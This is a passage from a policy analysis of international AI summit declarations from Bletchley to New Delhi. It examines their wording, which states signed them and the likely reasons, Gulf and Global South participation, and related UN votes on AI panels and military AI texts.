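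Several accounts overstated the Declaration's emphasis on safety. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) described a late draft as being about "safe and trustworthy" AI. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, wrote of a shift towards "voluntary safety measures". Fortune said the Declaration included "ethical safeguards and transparency", but it contains neither. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* quoted the line about secure and robust AI under the heading "AI safety abides". That heading is generous, because the line presents secure AI as a way to build trust and bring economic benefit.

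Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in New Delhi had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" in the corridors, with more urgency than ever, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the Declaration was too generic to protect the public.

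### A settled text and an unfinished list

The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February already had all of these omissions, so last-minute bargaining in New Delhi cannot explain them. That draft differs from the final text only in language corrections and the unfilled list of endorsers. The Council's copy is marked "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but none is known to be public. There is also no public account of which governments asked for changes. An earlier draft might have contained a sentence on risk that somebody later removed, or India might never have proposed one.

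Few people outside the negotiations knew what was in the text. On Friday 20 February, when India was expected to publish it, TIME could report little beyond one sentence quoted in an EU press release. That day India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, postponed publication until Saturday. "There is huge consensus on the declaration," he told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). "We are just trying to maximise the number."

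Vaishnaw had more than 70 signatories by then and hoped to pass 80. He compared the figure with the roughly 60 at Paris and said many foreign ministers were still discussing the text with the Indian government, according to Deccan Herald's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration*. Indian government sources told Business Today that the count was 80 by Saturday lunchtime (*India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries*, 2026). The text came out that evening with 88 signatories.

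The wording hardly changed after 10 February, which supports Vaishnaw's explanation that the host was waiting for signatures. A host struggling to agree on the wording might have said the same, and some ministers may have asked for amendments on the Friday and failed to get them.

The list kept growing after publication. A Chinese commentary reposted on the news portal Sina (2026) reproduces the list as of 24 February, with 89 states. Colombia is the only state on the Indian ministry's current list that is missing from that version, so it must have been the ninetieth to join.

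### Why the United States could endorse it

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he brought senior officials from the State and Commerce departments. He spoke on 20 February, the day before the Declaration came out, and did not mention it.

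"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He wanted AI policy to be local, and thought that centralised control and bureaucracy would stop the technology from improving people's lives. He praised the summit series for moving from safety to action to impact, but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He thought too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear", and gave the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as an example.

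He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". He accepted that the public needs some protection, and listed children, intellectual property, workers and freedom from censorship as subjects for American law, but not loss of control or weapons.

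A government with these views could endorse the New Delhi text because it sets no rules. The text also contains very little of what American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris.

| Reported American objection in 2025 | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" | Both in the title | Neither occurs |
| The United Nations | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No mention |
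| Coordinating international governance | One of six priorities | "Governance" does not occur |
| Environmental effects of AI | An observatory on energy use | Demand for energy and natural resources, as a reason for efficient systems |
| Existential risk | No mention | No mention |

The match is close enough to suggest that somebody drafted the text with Washington in mind. India had an obvious motive, since an American signature would set its summit apart from the French one. But India also had its own reasons to want a short text about adoption and access, and no government has confirmed that it cut anything to please the Americans.

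The Declaration's focus on wider adoption, skills and affordable access also suited Kratsios, who had come to promote American technology. He argued that countries should build "sovereign" AI from the best available components, preferably American ones. He announced financing programmes for developing countries that wanted to import them, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send technically trained volunteers to help.

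The endorsement fits less well with Kratsios's remark to delegates that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The New Delhi Declaration is close to purely symbolic, yet the United States joined it. Relations with India probably help explain this. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reports that the two governments released a joint declaration on the day of the speech, calling for an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, that day. It would have been odd to refuse to endorse India's summit text just then, especially when endorsing it had no downside.

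### What Britain said

Britain set out its aims on 16 February, five days before the declaration was published. The UK government's press release *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) is mostly about jobs, public services and investment. It mentions safety only in a quotation from David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, who wanted to unlock the benefits of AI "while baking in robust and fair safety standards that protect us all". It also lists Paris among the summits at which Britain had "consistently shaped the global agenda", without mentioning that Britain refused to sign the declaration there. In an interview with NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, AI minister Kanishka Narayan welcomed a shift away from abstract discussions of AI risk.

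No known British statement explains the endorsement, which is awkward given Britain's reasons for refusing the Paris Statement. Britain had complained that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The New Delhi Declaration is weaker on both points. It names no international body that deals with AI governance, and its security passage is a few vague lines. It also lacks the safety standards Lammy had asked for.

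Britain's endorsement therefore weakens the official account of its refusal in Paris, because if those two objections had been decisive in 2025, they should have been decisive again in 2026. A more obvious difference is that the United States also endorsed the text this time, so Britain did not have to choose between the host and Washington. The unofficial complaint that the Paris wording was "too restrictive" is also a more plausible explanation, because hardly anything in the New Delhi wording could restrict anyone. Trade may have mattered too. The press release valued British companies' revenue from India at more than £47.5 billion.

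More charitably, British ministers may have decided by 2026 that the summits were no longer the place to pursue national security, and that a development text was harmless as long as they could raise security elsewhere. What Britain signed later that year gives this some support.

### China's endorsement from a distance

One participant in the New Delhi summit found that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which noted that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. The holiday fell on 17 February, the second day of the event. China was still among the declaration's first 88 endorsers, so its low attendance should not be read as a boycott. A government does not need a large delegation to endorse a settled text, and several states had joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement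 without appearing on the attendance lists.

Beijing could easily accept the contents, since access to AI for all countries had been at the centre of its own proposals since 2023. The New Delhi text also supports open-source applications "where appropriate" and respects national sovereignty. It omits the clauses on sharing test results that might have troubled China in Seoul, as well as the human rights language of Bletchley and Paris. China did give something up, because the Declaration, unlike the Paris Statement, has no role for the United Nations.

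The commentary on Sina praised the Declaration for balancing development with security. It cites MeriTalk as its source, so it is a poor guide to official thinking. The translation attached to it renders "Secure" in the "Secure and Trusted AI" pillar as *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Chinese writers use the same word for AI safety, so the difference between the Bletchley and New Delhi vocabularies is partly lost in Chinese.

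### Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar

Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar are among the 34 states that had signed no summit statement before New Delhi's. The signatories therefore include unlikely pairs such as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States.

The simplest explanation for their signing is the change of host. Britain, South Korea and France had all imposed sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and had little reason to want it on their lists. India has maintained working relations with Russia and bought its oil. India, Russia and Iran are also all members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and Myanmar is India's neighbour.

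The text also made joining easy. At Bletchley and Paris, signatories accepted language on human rights, which could have embarrassed any of these four governments. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention human rights, and "democratic" appears only in the name of the charter, where it refers to spreading access to AI. Amnesty International, quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections".

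The four governments' signatures do not show what they think about catastrophic risk, because the declaration does not raise the subject. Their absence from the earlier lists is not evidence that they dismiss it. Russia's signature in particular is much less significant than it would have been at Bletchley or Seoul, where a nuclear power at odds with the West would have been endorsing a warning about AI.

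### The companies' pledge

The word "frontier" does appear in the title of a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February. *The Big Picture*, by the American consultancy The Asia Group, has the longest list of participants, with seven foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the same companies except Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese company.

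The companies made two voluntary commitments:

- to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form, as evidence on jobs, skills and productivity;
- to improve the testing of AI systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

As Global Government Forum and Fortune describe them, neither commitment deals with severe risk. All seven foreign companies had been among the first 16 to make the Seoul commitments on unacceptable risks. The New Delhi pledge leaves those commitments in place but does not renew or extend them.

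Both pledges involve testing, but for different purposes. After Seoul, a company might test whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent. Under the New Delhi commitment, it might test whether the model gives a farmer useful answers in Marathi. Multilingual tests might also expose safety gaps, since a model's safeguards sometimes work less well in languages for which it had little training data. But the commitment's stated aim is to make AI systems effective across languages, and participants keep "flexibility" in how they test.

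Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris Statement for ignoring catastrophic risks, responded fairly favorably to the pledge. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Fortune. He hoped the commitments would eventually lead to binding international agreements on safety.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

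No draft declaration for the Geneva summit was public as of early December 2026, and it is not certain that there will be one. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) refers only to "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches". It gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, which continues from New Delhi, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi text lacks, but safe use is a broader and milder subject than the dangers of frontier models. The council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit's direction and outcomes.

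Other Swiss statements are compatible with almost any text. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, which would allow the text to address severe risk again but would not require it. In July 2026 the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, wanted to stress the participation of developing countries and governance that works in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The organisers can also draw on outside advice in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), which brought together the views of a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions.

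Without waiting for the Geneva summit, nine governments signed a separate text on 9 November 2026, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which lists loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons among the risks to manage. Seven of the nine, including Britain, France and Japan, had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February, so their support for a text that omits catastrophic risk did not mean they had lost interest in the subject. The United States, China and India did not sign the Paris Declaration.

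## Gulf states and the Global South on the lists

Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026, although neither is on any of the four summit lists. Its text is stronger on extreme risk than any summit statement. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy, governments and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and developers commit to mechanisms for shutting their models down. A government can therefore take catastrophic risk seriously without having signed a summit statement. This matters most for the Gulf and the Global South, where most of the states missing from the lists are.

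### The six Gulf states

| State | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 (11 February list) | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | No | No | No | No |
| Kuwait | No | No | No | No |
| Oman | No | No | No | Yes |
| Qatar | No | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar did not sign the Bletchley declaration, and since every government there signed, they evidently did not attend. None of the four was among the 30 countries at Seoul either, so their first real chance to sign a declaration came in Paris.

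The entry for the UAE at Paris is less secure than the others, because no known Emirati statement confirms that it signed. The state news agency, in a report carried by Aletihad on 12 February 2025, named China, France and India as signatories and noted that the United States and the United Kingdom were missing, but did not mention the UAE's own position. By contrast, its report on an American-led statement on AI opportunities began with the news that the UAE had joined (Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit*). The omission is a small reason for doubt, but the French and Canadian copies of the list are better evidence.

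The UAE also had a good reason to please the host. On 6 February, four days before the summit opened, its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, joined Macron in Paris for the signing of a framework agreement on AI. The main project was a campus in France with up to a gigawatt of computing capacity, which the French presidency valued at €30 billion to €50 billion (Fortune, 2025). According to the Emirati president's website, the two countries would also explore joint investment in advanced chips, data centres and training (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris*, 2025). They also planned "virtual data embassies", which store data abroad but keep it under the owner's national law.

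Relations between France and the UAE stayed warm after the Paris summit. The two foreign ministers praised the agreement on 17 February, six days after the summit (French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, *UAE*, 2025). In July, a senior Emirati regulator and France's AI envoy co-chaired a meeting on AI governance in Geneva and published a summary of it (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, 2025). If a later version of the Paris list omitted the UAE, a quarrel with France would be one of the least likely reasons.

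### Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in Paris

Saudi Arabia attended the Paris summit. Its foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, led the delegation on behalf of the crown prince, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025). The ministry issued this account on 11 February, the day France published the list. It described the summit as a discussion of AI's effects on society and of stronger "multilateral action in the field of technology", and did not mention the joint statement. No known official Saudi source explains why the country is not on the list, so any explanation is conjecture.

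Riyadh may have wanted to stay close to Washington. Saudi Arabia has the same record on the four lists as the United States. In January 2025 the crown prince had told Trump that he wanted to expand Saudi investment and trade with the United States by $600 billion, so disagreeing publicly over a non-binding text may have looked unwise. But the UAE also depends on American security and chips, and it is on the list. The Saudi ministry also praised multilateral action, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to echo Washington, since American officials had reportedly disliked the statement's language on multilateralism.

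Saudi Arabia might instead have objected to something in the wording. The most likely candidate is perhaps the reference to "gender equality", which the Seoul ministers' text does not contain. Human rights are a less likely one, because Saudi ministers had accepted language on them at both earlier summits. Saudi Arabia almost certainly did not object to the word "inclusive", which the Americans reportedly opposed. On the first day of the summit, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, Abdullah Alghamdi, gave a speech much of which resembled the Paris Statement. He called for an "innovative, trustworthy, and inclusive AI ecosystem", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025). He also wanted under-represented communities to have a say in how countries govern AI.

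The simplest explanation is that some governments may not have finished approving the text by 11 February. The version that the Council of the European Union circulated three days before the summit still had a change to its title. Saudi Arabia could be among the unidentified states that signed after 11 February.

Kuwait's case also suggests that a state may be missing from a list without having objected to the declaration. Its minister of state for communications, Omar Al-Omar, led a delegation to Paris, where he and a colleague, Sheikh Fahad Nayef Al-Sabah, called for international work on regulation. Sheikh Fahad wanted a single framework for the responsible use of AI (Arab Times' *Kuwait delegation praises successful participation in Paris's 'Working for AI' summit* (2025)). His proposal went considerably further than the Paris Statement, but Kuwait is not on the list of 11 February, and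 the delegation gave no reason.

It is unclear whether Qatar and Bahrain sent officials to Paris. Neither opposes joint texts on AI in principle, since Bahrain signed the Paris Declaration and Qatar signed an American-led declaration on protecting sensitive technology in November 2026 (Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

### The Gulf's return at New Delhi

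Saudi Arabia endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Oman joined a summit list for the first time. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM focused on the $250 billion pledged at the summit for AI infrastructure in India, which it saw as an opportunity for energy companies and infrastructure funds in its region. A government with oil revenue to invest and electricity to sell has obvious reasons to welcome a text about building more AI. Because the United States also endorsed the declaration, Riyadh no longer had to choose between India and Washington, though that choice may never have been an obstacle.

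None of this reveals much about how Gulf governments see catastrophic risk. The dangers Alghamdi described in Paris were inequality, bias and AI that favours only certain groups. At later meetings in Geneva, he again discussed the "ethical and responsible adoption" of new technology, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*.

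The UAE's choices in November 2026 are a little more informative. It joined a French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), but it is not among the signatories of the Paris Declaration on loss of control and weapons from the same week. Perhaps nobody asked it to sign the second text. The UAE has not rejected commitments on risk altogether, since it agreed to the severe risk thresholds at Seoul, where two Emirati organisations also joined the companies' pledge.

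### Counts by region

| Region | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| South, Southeast and Central Asia | 4 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| All states on the list | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |

The Asian row includes Singapore, which is wealthy, and leaves out Iran. The Paris column again uses the 11 February list, so counting later signatories could raise some of its figures slightly.

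The number of African signatories quadrupled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but their share of the list rose only from 11% to 13%. The share from Latin America and the Caribbean stayed at about 7% through Paris, then doubled to 14% at New Delhi. Still, 39 of the 54 African members of the United Nations and 19 of the 33 members in Latin America and the Caribbean are on none of the four lists.

The African Union Commission also signed in Paris, but its signature should not count as support from all the African Union's members. All 27 EU member governments had voted on the EU's signature, whereas no comparable vote by African governments is known.

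### Invitation and subject

The record gives little support to the idea that developing countries stayed away while the summits were about danger and came once the subject was access. The New Delhi list has 25 states from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and 21 of them are not on the Seoul ministers' list. As far as the official records show, 20 of those 21 took no part in either of the first two summits, so they never had the chance to reject a text about catastrophic or severe risk. The other, Brazil, was very probably among the 30 countries announced for Seoul.

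The timing also suggests that invitations mattered more than the subject. The main change of subject, from risk to access and public benefit, came between Seoul and Paris, when the lists gained four states from Africa and two from Latin America and the Caribbean. Between Paris and New Delhi, when the subject changed much less, they gained five from Africa and nine from Latin America and the Caribbean. If the subject were the main cause, most of the increase should have come a year earlier.

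Each host seems to have drawn on its own diplomatic connections. All three African states at Bletchley (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) belong to the Commonwealth. Three of the four African newcomers in Paris (Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal) were once under French rule, the exception being South Africa.

New Delhi added eight African states to the series. Mauritius, Mozambique, the Seychelles and Tanzania lie on or in the Indian Ocean, and Egypt and Ethiopia belong to BRICS, as India does. Botswana and the Gambia fit neither description. Elsewhere, the newcomers included Fiji, Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago, which, like Mauritius, have large communities of Indian descent. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka also joined. Such patterns are easy to find after the fact and don't prove why a particular government signed, but together they explain who joined and when better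 than the summits' subject does.

India also worked harder for a long list than its predecessors, whereas Britain had deliberately kept Bletchley small.

The subject of a summit may still have mattered indirectly, because a small, poor country has more reason to send a minister to discuss skills and affordable computing than to discuss testing frontier models, which it has no laboratory to test. But no African government is known to have refused a text about severe risk and then accepted one about access. Sierra Leone did almost the opposite. It signed none of the four summit statements but later signed the Paris Declaration, which is about loss of control. One country cannot establish what the other 53 would do, but it shows that a poor state without a frontier AI company may still want to sign such a text.

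### Kenya and Rwanda: on all four lists

Kenya and Rwanda are the only African states on all four lists. The Bletchley text they signed uses the word "catastrophic", and the Seoul text gives more detailed examples of severe risk. The Paris and New Delhi texts contain neither.

Their signatures alone do not show whether these states signed out of concern about catastrophe or interest in access to AI, because the risk texts covered both. At Seoul, the ministers' statement that set out severe risk thresholds also committed them to "bridging AI and digital divides between and within countries". They wanted to help developing countries design AI as well as use it, and they asked for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity (AI Seoul Summit). A Kenyan or Rwandan minister could have signed because of those passages without having a strong view on risks such as models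 copying themselves.

In November 2024, Kenya became the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which works mainly on the science of testing advanced models. In 2026, Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, signed a call by The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, for governments to manage AI for the public good. Other signatories include Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

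The Kenyan news site Citizen Digital described the call to act on AI safety as a warning that came as Kenya and other countries were adopting AI more widely (Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act* (2026)). Africa Science News' *Mandela's Legacy in Action* reported that Thigo stressed how serious the matter was. He signed with his official title. A call by prominent individuals is not Kenyan policy, but his signature suggests that someone with influence over that policy takes AI safety seriously.

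Kenya was just as active on access. In Paris it helped to found the platform for public-interest AI, along with Nigeria and Morocco.

Rwanda's own initiatives have mostly been about development. In April 2025 it hosted a summit in Kigali on AI and economic opportunities for Africa's workforce, which the Paris signatories had said they looked forward to. Its agreement to the Seoul text is still the clearest evidence of its position on severe risk, but this evidence is weak because the text didn't require Rwanda to do anything about frontier models.

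A regional document suggests where African governments' concerns mostly lie. In a submission to a UN consultation, the Global Center on AI Governance sorts the risks in the African Union's AI strategy into four groups:

- environmental risks, including the dumping of used AI hardware in African countries;
- risks to whole systems, such as distorted elections and greater inequality;
- structural risks, such as cyberattacks, bias, threats to privacy and lost jobs;
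- risks to African values, for instance if frontier models displace indigenous knowledge because they learn from too little African material.

Cyberattacks were also a special concern at Bletchley, but biological weapons and loss of control do not appear in this summary. Kenya's record suggests that governments can hold both sets of concerns. If the summary is a fair guide, African states tended to accept catastrophic risk as a subject when others raised it, rather than raise it themselves.

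### Brazil: missing at Seoul

At Bletchley, Brazil accepted the warning of catastrophic harm, but it is the only one of the four states covered here that never agreed to the language on severe risk thresholds. It is not known to have objected to that language.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's 2024 speeches suggest different priorities. At the G7 summit in Italy in June, about three weeks after Seoul, he called for intergovernmental governance of AI, with a seat for every state. In September he told the UN General Assembly that AI was concentrating knowledge and power in a few companies and even fewer countries. He wanted AI to reflect the Global South and its cultural diversity.

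These speeches make it plausible that Brazil, like China, disliked the separate leaders' session at Seoul, where nearly all the countries were wealthy. However, Lula did not give this as his reason for missing Seoul, and there are more mundane explanations. Brazil was chairing the G20 that year and had its own meetings to run, and in May it was dealing with disastrous floods in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul. It may not have sent a minister to Seoul at all.

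Brazil's return in Paris needs no special explanation, because the Paris Statement's references to digital divides, market concentration and the United Nations were close to what Lula had asked for. His emphasis on access does not imply that he dismissed catastrophic risk, since a government worried about concentrated power could reasonably want stricter control of frontier models.

### Nigeria: missing at New Delhi

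Nigeria's record is harder to explain. It signed both texts about risk and the Paris Statement, but not the later New Delhi declaration, which focused most on access. If developing countries preferred access to safety, we would expect the opposite.

The content of the New Delhi Declaration is unlikely to explain why Nigeria did not sign. Nigeria had helped found the public-interest AI platform in Paris a year earlier, India was also a founder, and the new text committed its signatories to even less. There is no sign that Nigeria called the text too weak on danger, though it may have thought so. A government that wanted stronger language could have signed and added its own statement.

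An administrative delay seems more likely, although other states joined late and India's Ministry of External Affairs still does not list Nigeria. No known Nigerian statement gives a reason, and it is unclear whether Nigeria had a delegation in New Delhi with authority to endorse the text. Nigeria is Africa's most populous country, so its absence matters for any claim that the Declaration represents the continent.

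### Large states on none of the lists

Pakistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Vietnam each have more than 100 million people and are on none of the four lists. Argentina, Malaysia, Algeria, Iraq, Sudan, Uganda and Ghana are also missing from all four. South Africa signed only in Paris.

None of these countries was at Bletchley or among the 30 at Seoul, so their absence from the first two lists does not indicate their views. Paris and New Delhi were much larger, but the published totals for those summits do not show which of these governments sent a delegation, or whether anyone with authority to sign was there.

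Pakistan's absence from the New Delhi list is the easiest to explain. India and Pakistan had fought a short conflict in May 2025, and Pakistan would have been an unlikely guest at an Indian summit nine months later. Most other South Asian countries are on the list. The conflict does not explain Pakistan's position at the Paris summit, where its attendance is unclear.

Argentina is the most likely of them to have objected on principle, at least in Paris. In September 2024 President Javier Milei's government dissociated itself from the UN's Pact for the Future. The Paris signatories based their commitments to a UN dialogue and scientific panel on the Global Digital Compact, an annex to that pact. Milei was also a close ally of Trump. But the New Delhi text does not mention the United Nations, and the United States endorsed it, so neither reason explains why Argentina is missing from that list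 too.

The absence of Vietnam and Malaysia is more puzzling, because their neighbours have signed. Indonesia and Singapore are on all four lists, Cambodia is on two and Thailand is on one. A lack of interest in governing AI is unlikely to explain Vietnam's absence, because the country passed its own AI law in December 2025.

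## What the same states did in other AI votes and agreements

Recorded votes at the UN General Assembly show refusals that are missing from a list of summit signatories, and governments often explain how they voted. This section also covers the military AI summits, an international scientific report and two groupings formed in 2026. Several states made choices in these votes and agreements that would not be expected from their summit signatures.

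### The International AI Safety Report

Of all these choices, backing the International AI Safety Report has the most to do with catastrophic risk. Governments at Bletchley agreed to support this review of evidence. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Both editions cover misuse of general-purpose models and loss of human control.

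Thirty countries, including the United States, backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed that the United States declined to back the second, published in 2026. IISD, a Canadian research institute, names 28 countries with members on the second edition's advisory panel. The United Kingdom, which commissioned the report and houses its secretariat, makes 29. These are the 30 states that signed at Bletchley or joined the ministers' statement at Seoul, minus the United States.

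To back the report, a government only has to nominate someone to the panel, who then comments on the contents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. Still, a government that had come to see severe risk as a distraction could have quietly stopped nominating anyone.

The panel helps explain some of the gaps in the summit lists. Apart from Britain and the United States, eight of the original Bletchley states are missing from at least one later list. All eight had a member on the 2026 panel, so probably none of them had rejected AI risk as a subject. India also had a member on the panel in the month it hosted a summit whose declaration does not contain the word "risk".

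The American decision is harder to interpret. The first edition came out nine days after Trump took office, so nearly all the American work on it was done under Biden. The second edition found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown, and that methods of managing them were still insufficient. Kratsios, who complained in New Delhi about "speculative risks", probably did not welcome this. But that winter the administration also turned down international texts on AI that had nothing to do with catastrophe, so it might have stayed away whatever the report found.

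### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The Paris signatories had supported plans for both six months earlier.

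The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, which Denmark welcomed on behalf of the EU. The United States did not demand a vote on the AI panel, though that same day it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it.

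The United States took a harder line when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

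The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), she said the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. This is an odd description of a panel that summarises research, has no authority over anyone and includes two Americans. She also objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and to how the UN had chosen it, which may be why the administration let the panel through in August but opposed it in February. Neither account of her speech mentions extreme risk.

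China voted in favour. Its representative asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, as China had asked at the summits. The Associated Press reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia also voted in favour. Britain's representative urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

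India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE neither voted against the appointments nor abstained. This does not prove that they voted in favour, because 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not cast a vote. But all three belong to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that welcomed the Secretary-General's recommendations (Group of 77, 2026). The UAE's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also publicised one member's appointment in *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel*.

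A state's vote does not always show whether it supported the panel. Ukraine abstained, but its representative supported the panel and objected to one member, a Russian who he said had close links to Russian state institutions. Israel joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, so the Paris Statement's support for the same panel is probably not why Israel is not on the Paris list.

Governments split much more evenly on a second UN text. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on the governance of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the full Assembly is due to consider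 it in December.

The contents were fairly mild. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI and development, deals with support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Opponents mostly objected to the process:

- the EU thought the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun;
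- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural;
- Britain said the vote showed that the text did not have consensus;
- the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov gave a more political account, saying that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. Many of the governments that voted no objected to Russia's timing, and perhaps to Russia itself, rather than to the UN's work on AI, since they had backed the scientific panel in February. The Paris and New Delhi texts might also have drawn fewer signatures with different hosts.

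### Military AI and nuclear weapons

Military AI has its own summits, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series. Each has produced a non-binding text, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have stopped endorsing them.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
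| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS, a Singaporean research institute (2026). *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published by Dawn, implies that China also stayed out in 2023, but news reports from The Hague at the time counted it among the supporters.

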